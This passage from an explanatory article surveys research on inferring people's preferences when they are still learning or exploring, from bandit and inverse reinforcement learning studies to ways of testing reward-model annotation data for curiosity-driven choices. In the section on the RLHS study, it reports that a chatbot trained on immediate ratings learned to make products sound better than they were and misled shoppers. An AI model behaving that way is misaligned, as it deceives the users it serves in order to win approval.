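In four of the five cases, people did worse with a robot that ignored their learning than they would have done with no robot. Even the robot with the right model slightly hurt the nearly optimal player, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

A learner's mistakes are harder to correct for than random errors because one mistake can lead to another. Suppose someone tries a new slot machine once, wins nothing, and goes back to the old one. A robot that always plays the most requested machine will play the old one too, so the person never finds out that the new one is better. Chan and colleagues prove that this can go on forever. They also describe a robot that avoids the problem by occasionally playing each machine regardless of what the person requests. It does this less and less often, and otherwise plays the machine requested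 most. If the person most often asks for the machine with the best average so far, the robot's average loss per turn eventually falls to zero.

The easiest people to help were those who stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. They do poorly alone because they abandon good machines after a single loss, but the robot can tell from each request whether the last play won. With help, they fell only 3.5 points short of what they would have earned by always playing the best machine, compared with 3.2 points for the best unassisted players.

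Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, examined the harm to inference itself. Their simulated agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two rewarding squares, and sometimes slipped sideways. Each rewarding square could be worth from 0 to 4 points, giving 25 possible combinations. Before seeing any behavior, the algorithm gave each combination a 4 percent chance.

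An algorithm that mistook a learner for a settled expert gave the true combination a probability of just over 4 percent, even after watching 181 trips. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as bad. Inferences from the learner's individual trips were least accurate early on and improved as the learner settled down. Giles and Chan see this as a good reason to let people practice before recording their demonstrations.

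The algorithm didn't need an exact model of how the learners learned. The researchers varied a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how much learners rely on the rewards they received later in a trip rather than on their running estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, the algorithm gave the right combination at least a 20 percent chance if it assumed any setting from 0 to 0.8. That is encouraging, but these learners all used one family of learning methods. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, where the strategies differed more, a robot with the wrong model of learning often made things worse. Neither study included real people.

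### Why a learner can reveal more than an expert

Giles and Chan also found that learners can reveal preferences that experts' behavior hides. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two actions, which we can picture as buttons. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but sometimes the fruits are swapped. The observer sees which fruit comes out and wants to know which one the agent likes.

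Suppose the swaps happen half the time, so the buttons make no difference. An expert knows this and presses either one, so their choice reveals nothing about which fruit they like. But if a learner who doesn't know this presses A, gets an apple and presses A again, they probably like apples. Suppose getting the fruit they like raises their estimate of a button by 1, getting the other fruit lowers it by 1, and β is 1. After getting an apple from A, an apple lover will press A again 73 percent of the time and a banana lover 27 percent. An observer who started out undecided would be 73 percent sure that the learner likes apples after seeing one repeat.

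The learner's reaction to an experience reveals a preference, even though the reaction is based on a mistake about the buttons. This can also happen in more complicated settings. Giles and Chan built an environment with four possible reward functions that all make an expert behave identically. No matter how much of the expert's behavior the algorithm was given, it could do no better than a one-in-four guess. But after 500 trips by a learner with a β of 5, it assigned the right reward function a probability close to 1.

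Learners weren't always more informative than experts. On the grid, they revealed more when β was 2 but less when it was 10, because experts then rarely slipped up and were easy to interpret. In small random environments, a learner's trips revealed less than an expert's individually but more in total. Giles and Chan explain that an expert keeps answering the same very informative question, while a learner answers many different ones as new experiences change what they do.

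To use this information, an analyst has to see what the learner experienced, such as getting an apple. Purchase records and most interaction logs omit such experiences.

### Working backwards from the number of trials

An analyst who can't see any outcomes may still infer something from how long a person keeps trying the worse option. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) calls this the inverse bandit problem. The learner sees the reward from each choice and tries to maximize the total, but the observer sees only the sequence of choices.

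A standard bandit learner tries a worse option about this many times:

number of trials = c × ln(T) / gap²

T is the total number of choices, the gap is how much worse the option is on average, and c depends on the learning rule. The gap is squared because random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many trials. The logarithm appears because someone with more choices ahead would lose more by mistakenly dismissing the better option.

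Solving for the gap gives

gap = √(c × ln(T) / number of trials)

Suppose someone makes 10,000 choices between two options, c is 2, and they try the worse option 200 times. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so the gap is √(2 × 9.21 / 200), or about 0.30 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. If they had tried the worse option only 50 times, the gap would be 0.61, and if they had tried it 800 times, it would be 0.15.

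An algorithm that assumes fixed error would produce a very different estimate from the same record. With 9,800 choices against 200, it would put the preference at ln(9,800 / 200), or 3.9. If the person continued by the same rule to a million choices, they would try the worse option only about 300 times in all, and the estimate would more than double to 8.1, even though their tastes had not changed.

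The estimate of 0.30 is rough because c can differ between learners and even between options. If c were 4, the gap would be 0.43. Guo and colleagues show that an estimate based only on the count doesn't converge to the true gap, however long the record is. To do better, the observer has to know the learning rule and use the timing of the trials.

One popular rule is *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. The learner gives each option a score and picks the highest:

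score = average reward so far + √(2 × ln(T) / number of times tried)

The second term acts as an information bonus that shrinks with experience. When the learner last tried the worse option, that option must have had the higher score, but soon afterwards the better option did. The two scores were therefore nearly equal around that time, so the gap between the averages roughly equaled the difference between the bonuses. The observer can calculate the bonuses from the choices alone.

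Under another rule, *successive elimination*, the learner tries all the options in turn and drops one when its average falls clearly behind the best. The dropped option's last trial then shows when the gap between the two averages reached the threshold for dropping it, which is twice the UCB bonus.

The table applies these rules to someone who tried the worse of two options 200 times in 10,000 choices.

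| How the person decides | Gap implied by 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Rule unknown, c assumed to be 2 | 0.30 |
| UCB, with the last trial near the end | 0.26 |
| UCB, with the last trial at choice 5,000 | 0.24 |
| Successive elimination | 0.61 |
| Tries each option 200 times, then picks one for good | Could be any size |

The records in the last two rows would look exactly the same, because both people alternate between the options for 400 choices and then stick with one. The first person stopped alternating because the evidence had become strong enough, so the stopping point reveals the gap between the options. The second had decided in advance to stop after 400 choices, so the record shows only which option looked better.

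When the rule is known, Guo and colleagues' estimates improve with the number of trials almost as fast as if the observer had seen the rewards and averaged them. They also prove that no method can do much better. But good learners make few trials. Halving the error takes about four times as many, and because trials grow only with the logarithm of T, the record would have to grow from 10,000 choices to 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶. The goals of someone who explores more than necessary are much easier to infer.

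The researchers suggest applying this approach to records of past experiments. In a simulation based on real battery data, a UCB algorithm searched for the charging method that gave the longest battery life. The researchers could estimate battery life under each charging method using only the order of the algorithm's tests, and the estimates improved as the search went on. The approach suits such records because engineers know which algorithm they ran. Even if they didn't know the size of its bonuses, they could still compare how far each charging method fell short of the best, finding, for example, that one gap was twice as large as another.

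An observer can't look up the rule a person follows when choosing, and laboratory evidence suggests that many people don't follow the rules these methods assume. Their choices vary even when they repeat the same game, and some avoid the options they know least about. Guo and colleagues leave learners who choose partly at random to future work. The model of recommender users who accept anything that isn't clearly worse also depends on a known rule.

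### What an observer can learn without knowing the rule

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a predictor could infer under weaker assumptions. The predictor watches a learner's choices but never sees the rewards, and it gives a new estimate of the reward function at every step. The paper considers two kinds of learner.

The *no-regret learner* can use any method that keeps its *regret* low enough. Regret is the reward it has missed by not choosing the best option every time. After T choices, regret must be at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is √T, for example, the learner misses at most 100 points of reward over 10,000 choices, or 0.01 per choice. Over a million choices, it misses at most 0.001 per choice.

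For this learner, the predictor can find the best option by a very simple method, which is to guess that it is whatever the learner chose last. Each guess is then exactly as bad as the learner's previous choice. Added up, the guesses cost no more than the learner's own regret, plus at most 1 for the first guess, when there is nothing to copy and rewards run from 0 to 1:

total loss from the guesses ≤ 1 + f(T)

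In the example, the predictor loses at most 101 points over 10,000 guesses. A guess made just after an exploratory choice may well be wrong, but wrong guesses can't lose many points overall because the learner can't make many bad choices. When the best action depends on the situation, the predictor copies what the learner last did in the same situation, and the number of situations replaces the 1 in this bound.

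A no-regret learner's behavior may not reveal how *much* they prefer the best option. Someone who orders the same dish every night may love it and hate everything else on the menu, or may like all the dishes equally. Their regret is zero in both cases, so they count as a no-regret learner either way.

With two dishes, the true rewards could be 1 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.5. The safest guess is 0.75 and 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 per dish in either case, and observing more dinners won't reduce that error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method can guarantee its average error in estimating the strength of preferences will shrink to zero for every no-regret learner.

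The other learner, a *Boltzmann learner*, keeps making mistakes. It chooses according to the formula at the start of this section, but uses estimated values in place of the true ones. The estimates improve quickly enough that their total error grows more slowly than T. The predictor can then recover the strengths of preference by taking the log-odds of the learner's choices, as a reward model does for a single pair of answers, and dividing by β.

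If the learner has chosen A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and β is 1, the estimated difference is ln(4), or 1.39. The early choices distort these shares, but they matter less as the record grows. If the learner's total estimation error over T steps grows like √T, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error per step shrinks towards zero.

This calculation gave the wrong answer for the jazz listener, but the theorem shows when it eventually works. The theorem also covers curiosity if the information bonus shrinks fast enough. The bonus then counts as part of the error in the learner's early estimates, and later choices outweigh it. A bonus that never fades, as with someone who will always enjoy surprises, would end up in the estimated reward.

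The result has practical limits. The predictor needs the value of β, because the same 80 percent would imply a difference of only 0.69 if β were 2. The guarantee starts only once the learner has tried every option, and it is weak for options the learner rarely chooses. The learner also has to keep making mistakes. If two options differ by 0.30 and β is 1, this learner will choose the worse one 43 percent of the time forever. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann formula describes an inability to choose perfectly and is not in itself a model of exploration.

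The impossibility result is compatible with the work of Guo and colleagues, who recovered the size of the gaps from a learner with very low regret, because a UCB learner has to keep testing the alternatives. If they like two dishes equally, their rule makes them order both again and again, so if they seldom order one, they must like it less. No-regret learners in general don't have to test anything, so one who orders the same dish every night might have started with a good dish by luck.

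| What the observer assumes | What they can recover |
|---|---|
| The learner's regret stays low, by whatever method | The best option, but not by how much it is better |
| The learner uses UCB or successive elimination, with known settings | The size of each gap |
| The same, with unknown settings | How large the gaps are relative to one another |
| The learner explores for a fixed time, then picks one option | Which option they picked |
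| The learner's choices settle into the Boltzmann formula, with a known β | The size of each difference |

The weak assumption in the top row may be enough for a system that only has to recommend someone's favorite, but it wouldn't be enough for one that has to weigh one preference against another, for example to decide whether a slightly better restaurant is worth a long drive.

### Can behavior alone reveal the learning rule?

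Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without further assumptions, an algorithm cannot infer both the learning rule and the goals from behavior, however much of it is observed.

A person can be modeled as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behavior and includes every bias and mistake. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out the reward function, because for any reward function, some planner would turn it into the observed behavior.

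For example, all of these explain a diner who always goes where the food is best:

- They want good food and are good at getting it.
- They want bad food and always do the opposite of what would get it.
- They want nothing, and go to these restaurants out of pure habit.
- They want only to do exactly what they do.

Watching the diner in more towns wouldn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever they do there. In this respect, the problem is worse than the one with the walker and the park. If the observer can't rule out any reward function, an AI system acting on the person's behalf could also do far worse than the best possible behavior. Whatever the system does, there is some possible reward function under which it falls short of the best behavior by at least half as much as the worst behavior could.

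When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both a planner and a reward function. A program for "this person does what they do out of habit" needs to contain little more than the behavior itself, so it is close to the shortest possible. Changing "wants good food and gets it" to "wants bad food and does the opposite" takes only a couple of minus signs, so those two programs are almost equally long.

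Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify what counts as a bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A full explanation of their behavior would have to say how much of each price was a mistake and how much was taste.

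That conjecture is the easiest part to attack. One objection is that the arguments show only that the sensible explanation is complicated. Human behavior is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might contain the person's real wants and biases. Another is that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty starting point plus a law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still expect simplicity to lead them to better laws.

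Even if this reply is right about the conjecture, it doesn't deal with the minus signs. A preference for short programs gives almost no reason to conclude that someone loves good food rather than that they hate it and always fail to avoid it. Physicists also don't need to separate wants from mistakes to predict what will happen, and neither would an AI system that only had to predict people's behavior. But an AI system meant to give people what they want does need to separate them.

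Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. To do so, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behavior alone. The researchers call these *normative assumptions*. For exploration, a useful one might be that people don't usually try things in order to be disappointed. This wouldn't tell an analyst how much of a particular choice was curiosity, but it would rule out the explanation with the minus signs, in which people choose what they least want.

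Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, base a method on one such assumption. They point out that the usual statistical methods tend to assign a high reward to whatever people do often, even when it isn't what serves them best. Their method has the analyst set a limit on how far each person's behavior could fall short of the best possible, instead of modeling how people make mistakes. The algorithm then keeps every reward function that is consistent with all of these limits.

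Suppose two listeners have the same tastes, and an analyst believes that neither loses more than 0.1 in reward per play, on average, by playing the worse genre. The first listener plays jazz 60 percent of the time and folk the rest. If jazz is better, this listener loses the difference in reward between the genres on 40 percent of plays, so the difference can be at most 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. If folk is better, they lose it on 60 percent of plays, so it can be at most 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. The second listener plays jazz 95 percent of the time, which lowers the limit on folk's advantage to 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.11. From both records, the analyst can conclude that jazz is between 0.11 worse and 0.25 better than folk.

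Kim and colleagues prove that adding people to the data can narrow the range of possible reward functions but never widen it. If people's behavior varies enough, the algorithm can come close to the reward functions that would justify the best behavior, even if nobody in the data behaves nearly that well. The method also outperformed the alternatives in their tests on grid worlds and on training language models.

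The method doesn't need a model of learning, but someone has to supply the limits. In the example, the range still includes the possibility that the listeners like jazz and folk equally, so the analyst needs another reason to prefer one answer within it. If the limit is too strict, the algorithm may rule out the true answer. If a listener exploring folk were losing 0.2 per play and the analyst had allowed for only 0.1, the analyst would mistake some of that loss for taste.

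## How can a team test its own data for exploratory choices?

How someone learns is hard to guess from a finished record of their choices. If a team is still collecting data, it is easier to change the conditions under which people choose and see whether their choices change.

### A randomized test

The most direct test uses the same logic as the Horizon Task. Annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers, and the team randomly assigns each comparison to one of two arms. In the *linked* arm, the answer the annotator chooses continues the conversation. In the *unlinked* arm, the computer picks one of the two answers at random, with equal odds, to continue it. Annotators know which arm they are in before they choose. The work is the same in both arms, but choosing an answer lets annotators see more of it only in the linked arm.

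The team also has to record in advance which answer in each pair is less familiar to the annotators. Otherwise, curiosity about A in some pairs and about B in others would cancel out.

No published study appears to have run this test on chatbot comparisons, so the numbers here are only an illustration. In the earlier example, informed annotators would like an unusual answer, A, less than a conventional one by 0.5, but curiosity adds 0.8 to its apparent value. If the unlinked arm removes that curiosity, 57.4 percent of annotators will choose A in the linked arm and 37.8 percent in the unlinked arm. Subtracting the log-odds gives

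estimated bonus = ln(57.4 / 42.6) − ln(37.8 / 62.2) = 0.30 − (−0.50) = 0.80

The unlinked arm also gives the team the preference itself, −0.50.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team needs about

choices per arm = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two shares. The number rises steeply as the bonus gets smaller.

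| True bonus | Share choosing A, linked | Share choosing A, unlinked | Choices needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 100 |
| 0.4 | 47.5% | 37.8% | 400 |
| 0.2 | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 40.1% | 37.8% | 6,600 |

With 100 choices per arm, the team could detect a bonus of 0.8 but not measure it precisely. The 95 percent interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.4, and narrowing it to 0.1 on either side would take about 3,200 choices per arm.

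These figures assume that choices are independent. If each annotator makes ten choices in one arm, and any two choices by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 1.9 times as many choices.

A small pilot can help with planning. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments for studies that test whether people prefer one model to another. If 56 percent of 50 people in the pilot prefer the new model, the full study needs about 730 judgments, by Lee's formula, to have a 90 percent chance of confirming the difference. But with only 50 people, the true share could easily be anywhere from 42 to 70 percent, so 730 is a rough guide. Comparing two arms takes twice as many choices in each arm as testing one share against 50 percent. Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive result as proof that two models are equal. Similarly,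 a team that finds no difference after 100 choices per arm has ruled out only a large bonus.

Averaging over very different pairs can make a bonus look smaller than it is. Suppose A trails by 2.5 in half of the pairs and leads by 1.5 in the other half. A bonus of 0.8 in every pair would raise A's overall share from 44.7 to 53.2 percent, but the calculation above would put the bonus at only 0.34. The team should therefore use the same pairs in both arms and compare the arms pair by pair.

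### What the difference includes

Annotators in the linked arm may choose A because they expect the rest of the conversation to go well, not because they want to learn anything. A third, *read-only* arm can help separate these motives. There, the chosen answer continues the conversation, but someone else writes the remaining messages and the annotator makes no more choices.

| Why an annotator might choose A | Linked | Read-only | Unlinked |
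|---|---|---|---|
| A is the better answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They enjoy A because it is strange | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They expect the rest of the conversation to go well | Yes | Yes | No |
| They want to see the rest for its own sake | Yes | Yes | No |
| They can use what they learn in later choices | Yes | No | No |

The difference between the linked and unlinked arms reflects the last three reasons together, while the difference between the linked and read-only arms isolates the last one. This works only if annotators can't apply what they learn to their next task, so the team might tell them that every conversation involves a different model.

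The test does not detect intrinsic curiosity that the answer itself satisfies, because someone who picks A for its strangeness will pick it in all three arms.

Annotators may also take less care when their choice has no effect. If this doubles the noise in the unlinked arm, 43.8 percent will choose A there instead of 37.8 percent, and the estimated bonus will fall from 0.8 to 0.55. Carelessness can also lead the team to estimate a bonus where none exists. If annotators aren't curious but prefer the unusual answer by 0.5, 62.2 percent will choose it in the linked arm and 56.2 percent in an unlinked arm with doubled noise, so the team will estimate a bonus of 0.25.

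To correct for this, the team can include pairs in which both answers are equally familiar, like the [2 2] games in the Horizon Task. Curiosity shouldn't favor either answer in these pairs, so if preferences are weaker in the unlinked arm, the cause is probably lower effort. If the log-odds for these pairs are half as large in the unlinked arm as in the linked arm, the team can double the unlinked log-odds for the other pairs. This assumes that lower effort affects both kinds of pairs equally.

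The closest published experiment shows that consequences can change behavior a great deal. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analyzed data from 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. They told a random half that the system was learning their tastes and would recommend songs to them at the end, and told the others that it was learning what people in general like. Both groups heard randomly chosen songs.

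People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes per session, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time on average. They seem to have been sifting through songs to give the system more information. Cen and colleagues doubt that people were only doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, because people also clicked more on other controls that the instructions never mentioned.

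These listeners were teaching the system about themselves, whereas an exploring annotator wants to learn about the system. The experiment also counted likes and dislikes together, so the main result doesn't show whether people's apparent tastes changed. But it supports the worry about effort, since people gave much less feedback when they had nothing to gain from it.

### Letting people try everything first

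People have less reason to choose an option out of curiosity if they can try it before choosing. Some teams already allow this for other reasons. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), annotators had to listen to two spoken answers in full before choosing between them. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site where visitors compare programs written by two anonymous models. Visitors can run both programs, interact with them and edit the code before they vote. In one example, the code for two photo gallery programs looked reasonable, but one program produced a clearly better page.

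In a continuing conversation, annotators could send their next message to both models and read both replies before choosing. This roughly doubles their reading, and they may still wonder what would happen one turn later.

The team should check that people try both options. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had 300 people compare answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers blurred the text except where annotators pointed the mouse, so they could track what was read. Annotators tended to skip the later parts of answers. In 54 percent of comparisons, they returned to text they had already read, most often in the answer they went on to choose.

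Letting people try both options before they choose should bring their choices closer to their informed preferences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of curiosity. If fewer people then choose A, they may have satisfied their curiosity or found A worse than they expected. The team can add this trial step to the randomized test. If curiosity caused the difference between the linked and unlinked arms, that difference should shrink when everyone can try both options first.

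### Asking before and after use

A rating after use shows how an option turned out, which can be very different from how it seemed when the person chose it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with 200 people who used a chatbot to shop for products that had to meet a requirement, such as an 8K screen. People rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy. After learning whether the product met the requirement, buyers could return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

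| How the researchers trained the chatbot | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On feedback given after seeing a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a team that collected only those would have missed the problem. In both cases, a language model playing the customer provided the training feedback, but people provided the ratings in the table.

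The low second ratings don't show that people were exploring, because a shopper can rate a product low either after trying something new and disliking it or after being led to expect something better. These shoppers were misled rather than curious, since training on immediate feedback had taught the chatbot to make products sound better than they were.

To tell exploration from disappointment, the team also needs a rating from before the choice, like the brand ratings that economists collected from computer buyers. If a person chose A over B and gave A a low rating after using it, the low rating points to exploration only if the person had expected B to be better.

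Some projects already collect suitable data. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere language model, annotators score each answer from 1 to 5 before saying which they prefer. A choice that contradicts the annotator's own scores is worth examining, although it could be a mistake rather than an exploratory choice. Before talking to any model, participants in the PRISM dataset wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Researchers could check whether someone's early choices fit that description less well than their later ones.

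When a conversation will continue, the simplest test is to ask annotators both "Which answer is better?" and "Which would you like to continue with?" An annotator who picks different answers thinks one is better but wants to explore the other. Some may pick the same answer twice to seem consistent, so the team should also try putting the two questions to different people.

People normally rate only what they chose, which makes the ratings hard to compare. The unlinked arm avoids this problem because a coin toss decides which answer each person continues with. If people who got A rate the conversation 3.2 on average and people who got B rate it 3.6, the gap is a fair estimate of how much better B turns out to be on average, as long as about the same share of each group leaves a rating.

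### Ties and uncertainty

Annotators who have to pick A or B may let curiosity decide when they have no preference. A "no preference" button gives them an alternative, but the Bradley-Terry model then needs a way to handle ties. One standard extension adds a margin, m, by which an answer has to win:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(m − d))

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(m + d))

Here d is A's lead over B, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When m is 0, there are no ties and this is the ordinary model. The table uses m = 0.5.

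| | Chooses A | Tie | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference of −0.5, no curiosity | 27% | 23% | 50% |
| The same preference plus a bonus of 0.8 | 45% | 24% | 31% |

Curiosity moves many people from B to A but hardly changes the share of ties, so the team can't use that share to detect a bonus. The team also can't use this model to separate the bonus from the preference, because d is still the sum of the two.

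How a team counts ties affects its estimate of d. In the top row, the full model recovers −0.50. Leaving out ties, as Lee does, gives −0.62, and counting each tie as half a win for both sides, as *Command A* does, gives −0.47. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits from training reward models with a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, but it had no real human dataset with ties.

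A tie may be better evidence about the question than about the answers. Two models of very different quality can both correctly name the capital of France, for example. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of public votes in which 30 to 40 percent were draws. Ignoring the draws when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5 to 3 percent on average, depending on the rating system. Draws were 37 percent more likely than wins or losses on the easiest questions, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings.

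The team should also separate "these are equally good" from "I can't tell". The form for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a tie button and another labeled "Both bad / cannot judge". The second button groups annotators who know that both answers are wrong, and so have little left to learn, with those who can't judge the answers and may have good reason to explore. A separate "can't tell" button would help the team find pairs worth using in the randomized test, although a curious annotator might still choose A instead of admitting uncertainty.

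### Confidence and strength of preference

In one study, asking people how strongly they preferred an answer helped less than measuring how much they agreed with each other. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers and said whether their preference was slight or clear. Using these ratings of strength improved the score on a standard test by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Using the amount of agreement among the four people improved it by 3.0 points.

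*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, then trained and tested its main model only on the strong ones. But the two repeat rates come from just 46 and 29 comparisons, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

Low confidence isn't a measure of curiosity, because an unsure annotator may be guessing, and one who is certain that B is better may still choose A to see what happens. Agreement between annotators doesn't rule out curiosity, since four annotators who are all curious about the same new format will all choose it.

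When users compare answers themselves, a team can try to estimate how reliable each user is. Cai and Li do this in *Users as Annotators* (2025) by showing users answers from two different models, or two versions of one model, and then filtering out low-quality choices. This can remove careless users, but a user who always tries the newer model could look reliable if that model is usually better and unreliable if it is usually worse. A consistently curious person can also look reliable when a team repeats questions without warning or uses the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

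### Response times

Response times cost almost nothing to record, and in theory they reveal how strong a preference is. As in the slot-machine research, the usual model assumes that people gather noisy evidence until they have enough to decide, so they choose quickly when A is much better than B. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and

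d = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / (2 × average response time)

with time in units that depend on how noisy the evidence is.

Response times help most when people almost always agree. If A leads by 5, 99.3 percent of people choose it, and if it leads by 8, 99.97 percent do. Telling these cases apart from choices alone would take a great many choices, but the average response time is 37 percent shorter when A leads by 8. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that response times can greatly reduce the data needed to learn strong preferences, and their experiments with images support this. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses a less specific model of how people decide, but the analyst still has to assume how the ratio of average choice to average response time depends on the options.

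Response times don't distinguish curiosity from preference. If answer A trails answer B by 0.5 in preference but gains 0.8 from curiosity, evidence for A builds up at the same rate as if people simply preferred it by 0.3, so the choices and response times are identical.

Real response times also don't always follow the theory. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, they were not a useful sign of preference strength. The researchers suspect this was because annotators also had to rate categories and justify their choices, which added to the recorded time. But De Langis and colleagues found that longer reading times went with lower agreement between annotators, as the theory would predict if those comparisons were harder.

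A team that records response times should stop timing when the annotator chooses, before asking anything else. It should compare times only within the same annotator and adjust for the length of the answers. The times may be most useful as a check on the randomized test, because if people read much faster in the unlinked arm, they are probably taking less care.

### Matching the test to the data

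The cost of these tests depends mostly on how long each choice takes. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or 30 cents per comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid $14 an hour for sessions of about half an hour with 15 comparisons, or about 47 cents per comparison, including the time people spent describing themselves. At that hourly rate, a five-minute conversation costs about $1.17. A randomized test with 100 conversations per arm would cost about $230, and one that could detect a bonus of 0.2 would cost about $3,800. These figures leave out recruitment fees and the work of building the test.

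A team with only a click log can still run new experiments on its site. For example, it could give a random group of shoppers longer previews of unfamiliar products. If that group opens fewer product pages than other shoppers but buys just as much, many of the clicks in the log were probably made to get information. The team can also compare people's first choices with their later ones, after checking the analysis on simulated users who have no curiosity.

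| Type of data | Usable tests | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off comparison | Separate scores for each answer; "no preference" and "can't tell" buttons; hidden repeats | People read both answers and can learn nothing more by choosing one | About 30 to 50 cents per extra judgment |
| Continuing dialogue | Linked, read-only and unlinked arms; asking which answer is better and which to continue with | The arms differ only in what a choice leads to, and the team can correct for lower effort | Roughly $230 to detect a large bonus with two arms, and thousands of dollars for a small one |
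| Click log | Randomized previews; first choices compared with later ones; simulated users | The log shows what is new to each user, and users who stay resemble those who leave | Little for existing data, but new experiments need engineering time and many users |
| Log with outcomes | Ratings before and after use; whether people choose the option again | The recorded outcome is what users care about, and those who leave ratings resemble those who don't | Extra questions for users, and a wait for the outcomes |

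## Should exploratory choices be removed from training data?

A team that finds exploratory choices in its data can drop them, or keep them and try to model the exploration. It can also treat curiosity as something people want and build a system that satisfies it.

### Dropping early and inconsistent choices

The simplest approach is to filter out each person's first few choices, along with any that conflict with their later ones, and train on the rest. This works well for the jazz listener whose first plays were mostly folk, because their later plays are a better guide to their taste.

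Developers already filter comparisons to remove mistakes, which can help. In experiments on Anthropic's data, *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that a reward model produced better results when trained only on pairs the researchers classed as robust. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps an annotator's choice if it matches the rankings of two reward models and otherwise reverses it. People who checked the results agreed with 86 percent of the choices it kept and 92 percent of its reversals. With one ordinary reward model as the filter, the figures were 69 and 57 percent.

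A filter like this could make a curiosity bonus worse. In the earlier example, curiosity led the reward model to score an unusual answer, A, above the answer that informed annotators would prefer. If the team then reverses every choice the model disagrees with, every comparison between the two answers will favor A. Human checks would catch this only if the checkers were less curious about A than the annotators were.

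Estimates of a dataset's noise don't show how much of it to drop either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy comparisons at 39 percent in Anthropic's data and under 4 percent in HelpSteer, another dataset with human judgments. Carelessness, curiosity and real differences of opinion could all contribute to the higher figure, so a team that dropped that share might mostly be removing the choices of people with unusual tastes.

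### When settled choices are wrong

Filtering out early choices also assumes that people know what they like by the time their choices become consistent. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, argue that they often don't. Trying something new usually means giving up something familiar, so it makes sense to leave some things untried. But people who wrongly expect to dislike something may never find out that they like it. One of the three economists avoided celeriac for years because she thought it would taste bad, and liked it when she tried it.

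They tested the idea with an online game that 646 people completed for real money:

1. In each round, participants had enough to buy either three or six units of food. Bread was always on sale and earned 65 points a unit.
2. There were also ten imaginary fruits, each of which appeared in a quarter or a half of the rounds. A fruit's true value was between 50 and 80 points, and it never changed.
3. Participants at first saw only a rough guess of each fruit's value. The guess could be wrong by up to 25 points for some participants and up to 49 for others.
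4. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value from then on.
5. The game lasted 10 or 20 rounds, and participants knew which.

Suppose a fruit is worth 75 points and the guess can be wrong by up to 25. The guess then has a 29 percent chance of being below 65. If it is, someone who simply trusts the guesses will keep buying bread and never learn that the fruit is better. If the guess is too high, they will buy the fruit and discover the mistake.

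| At the end of the game | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried every fruit | 16% | 50% |
| Had tried every fruit that was better than bread | 26% | 58% |
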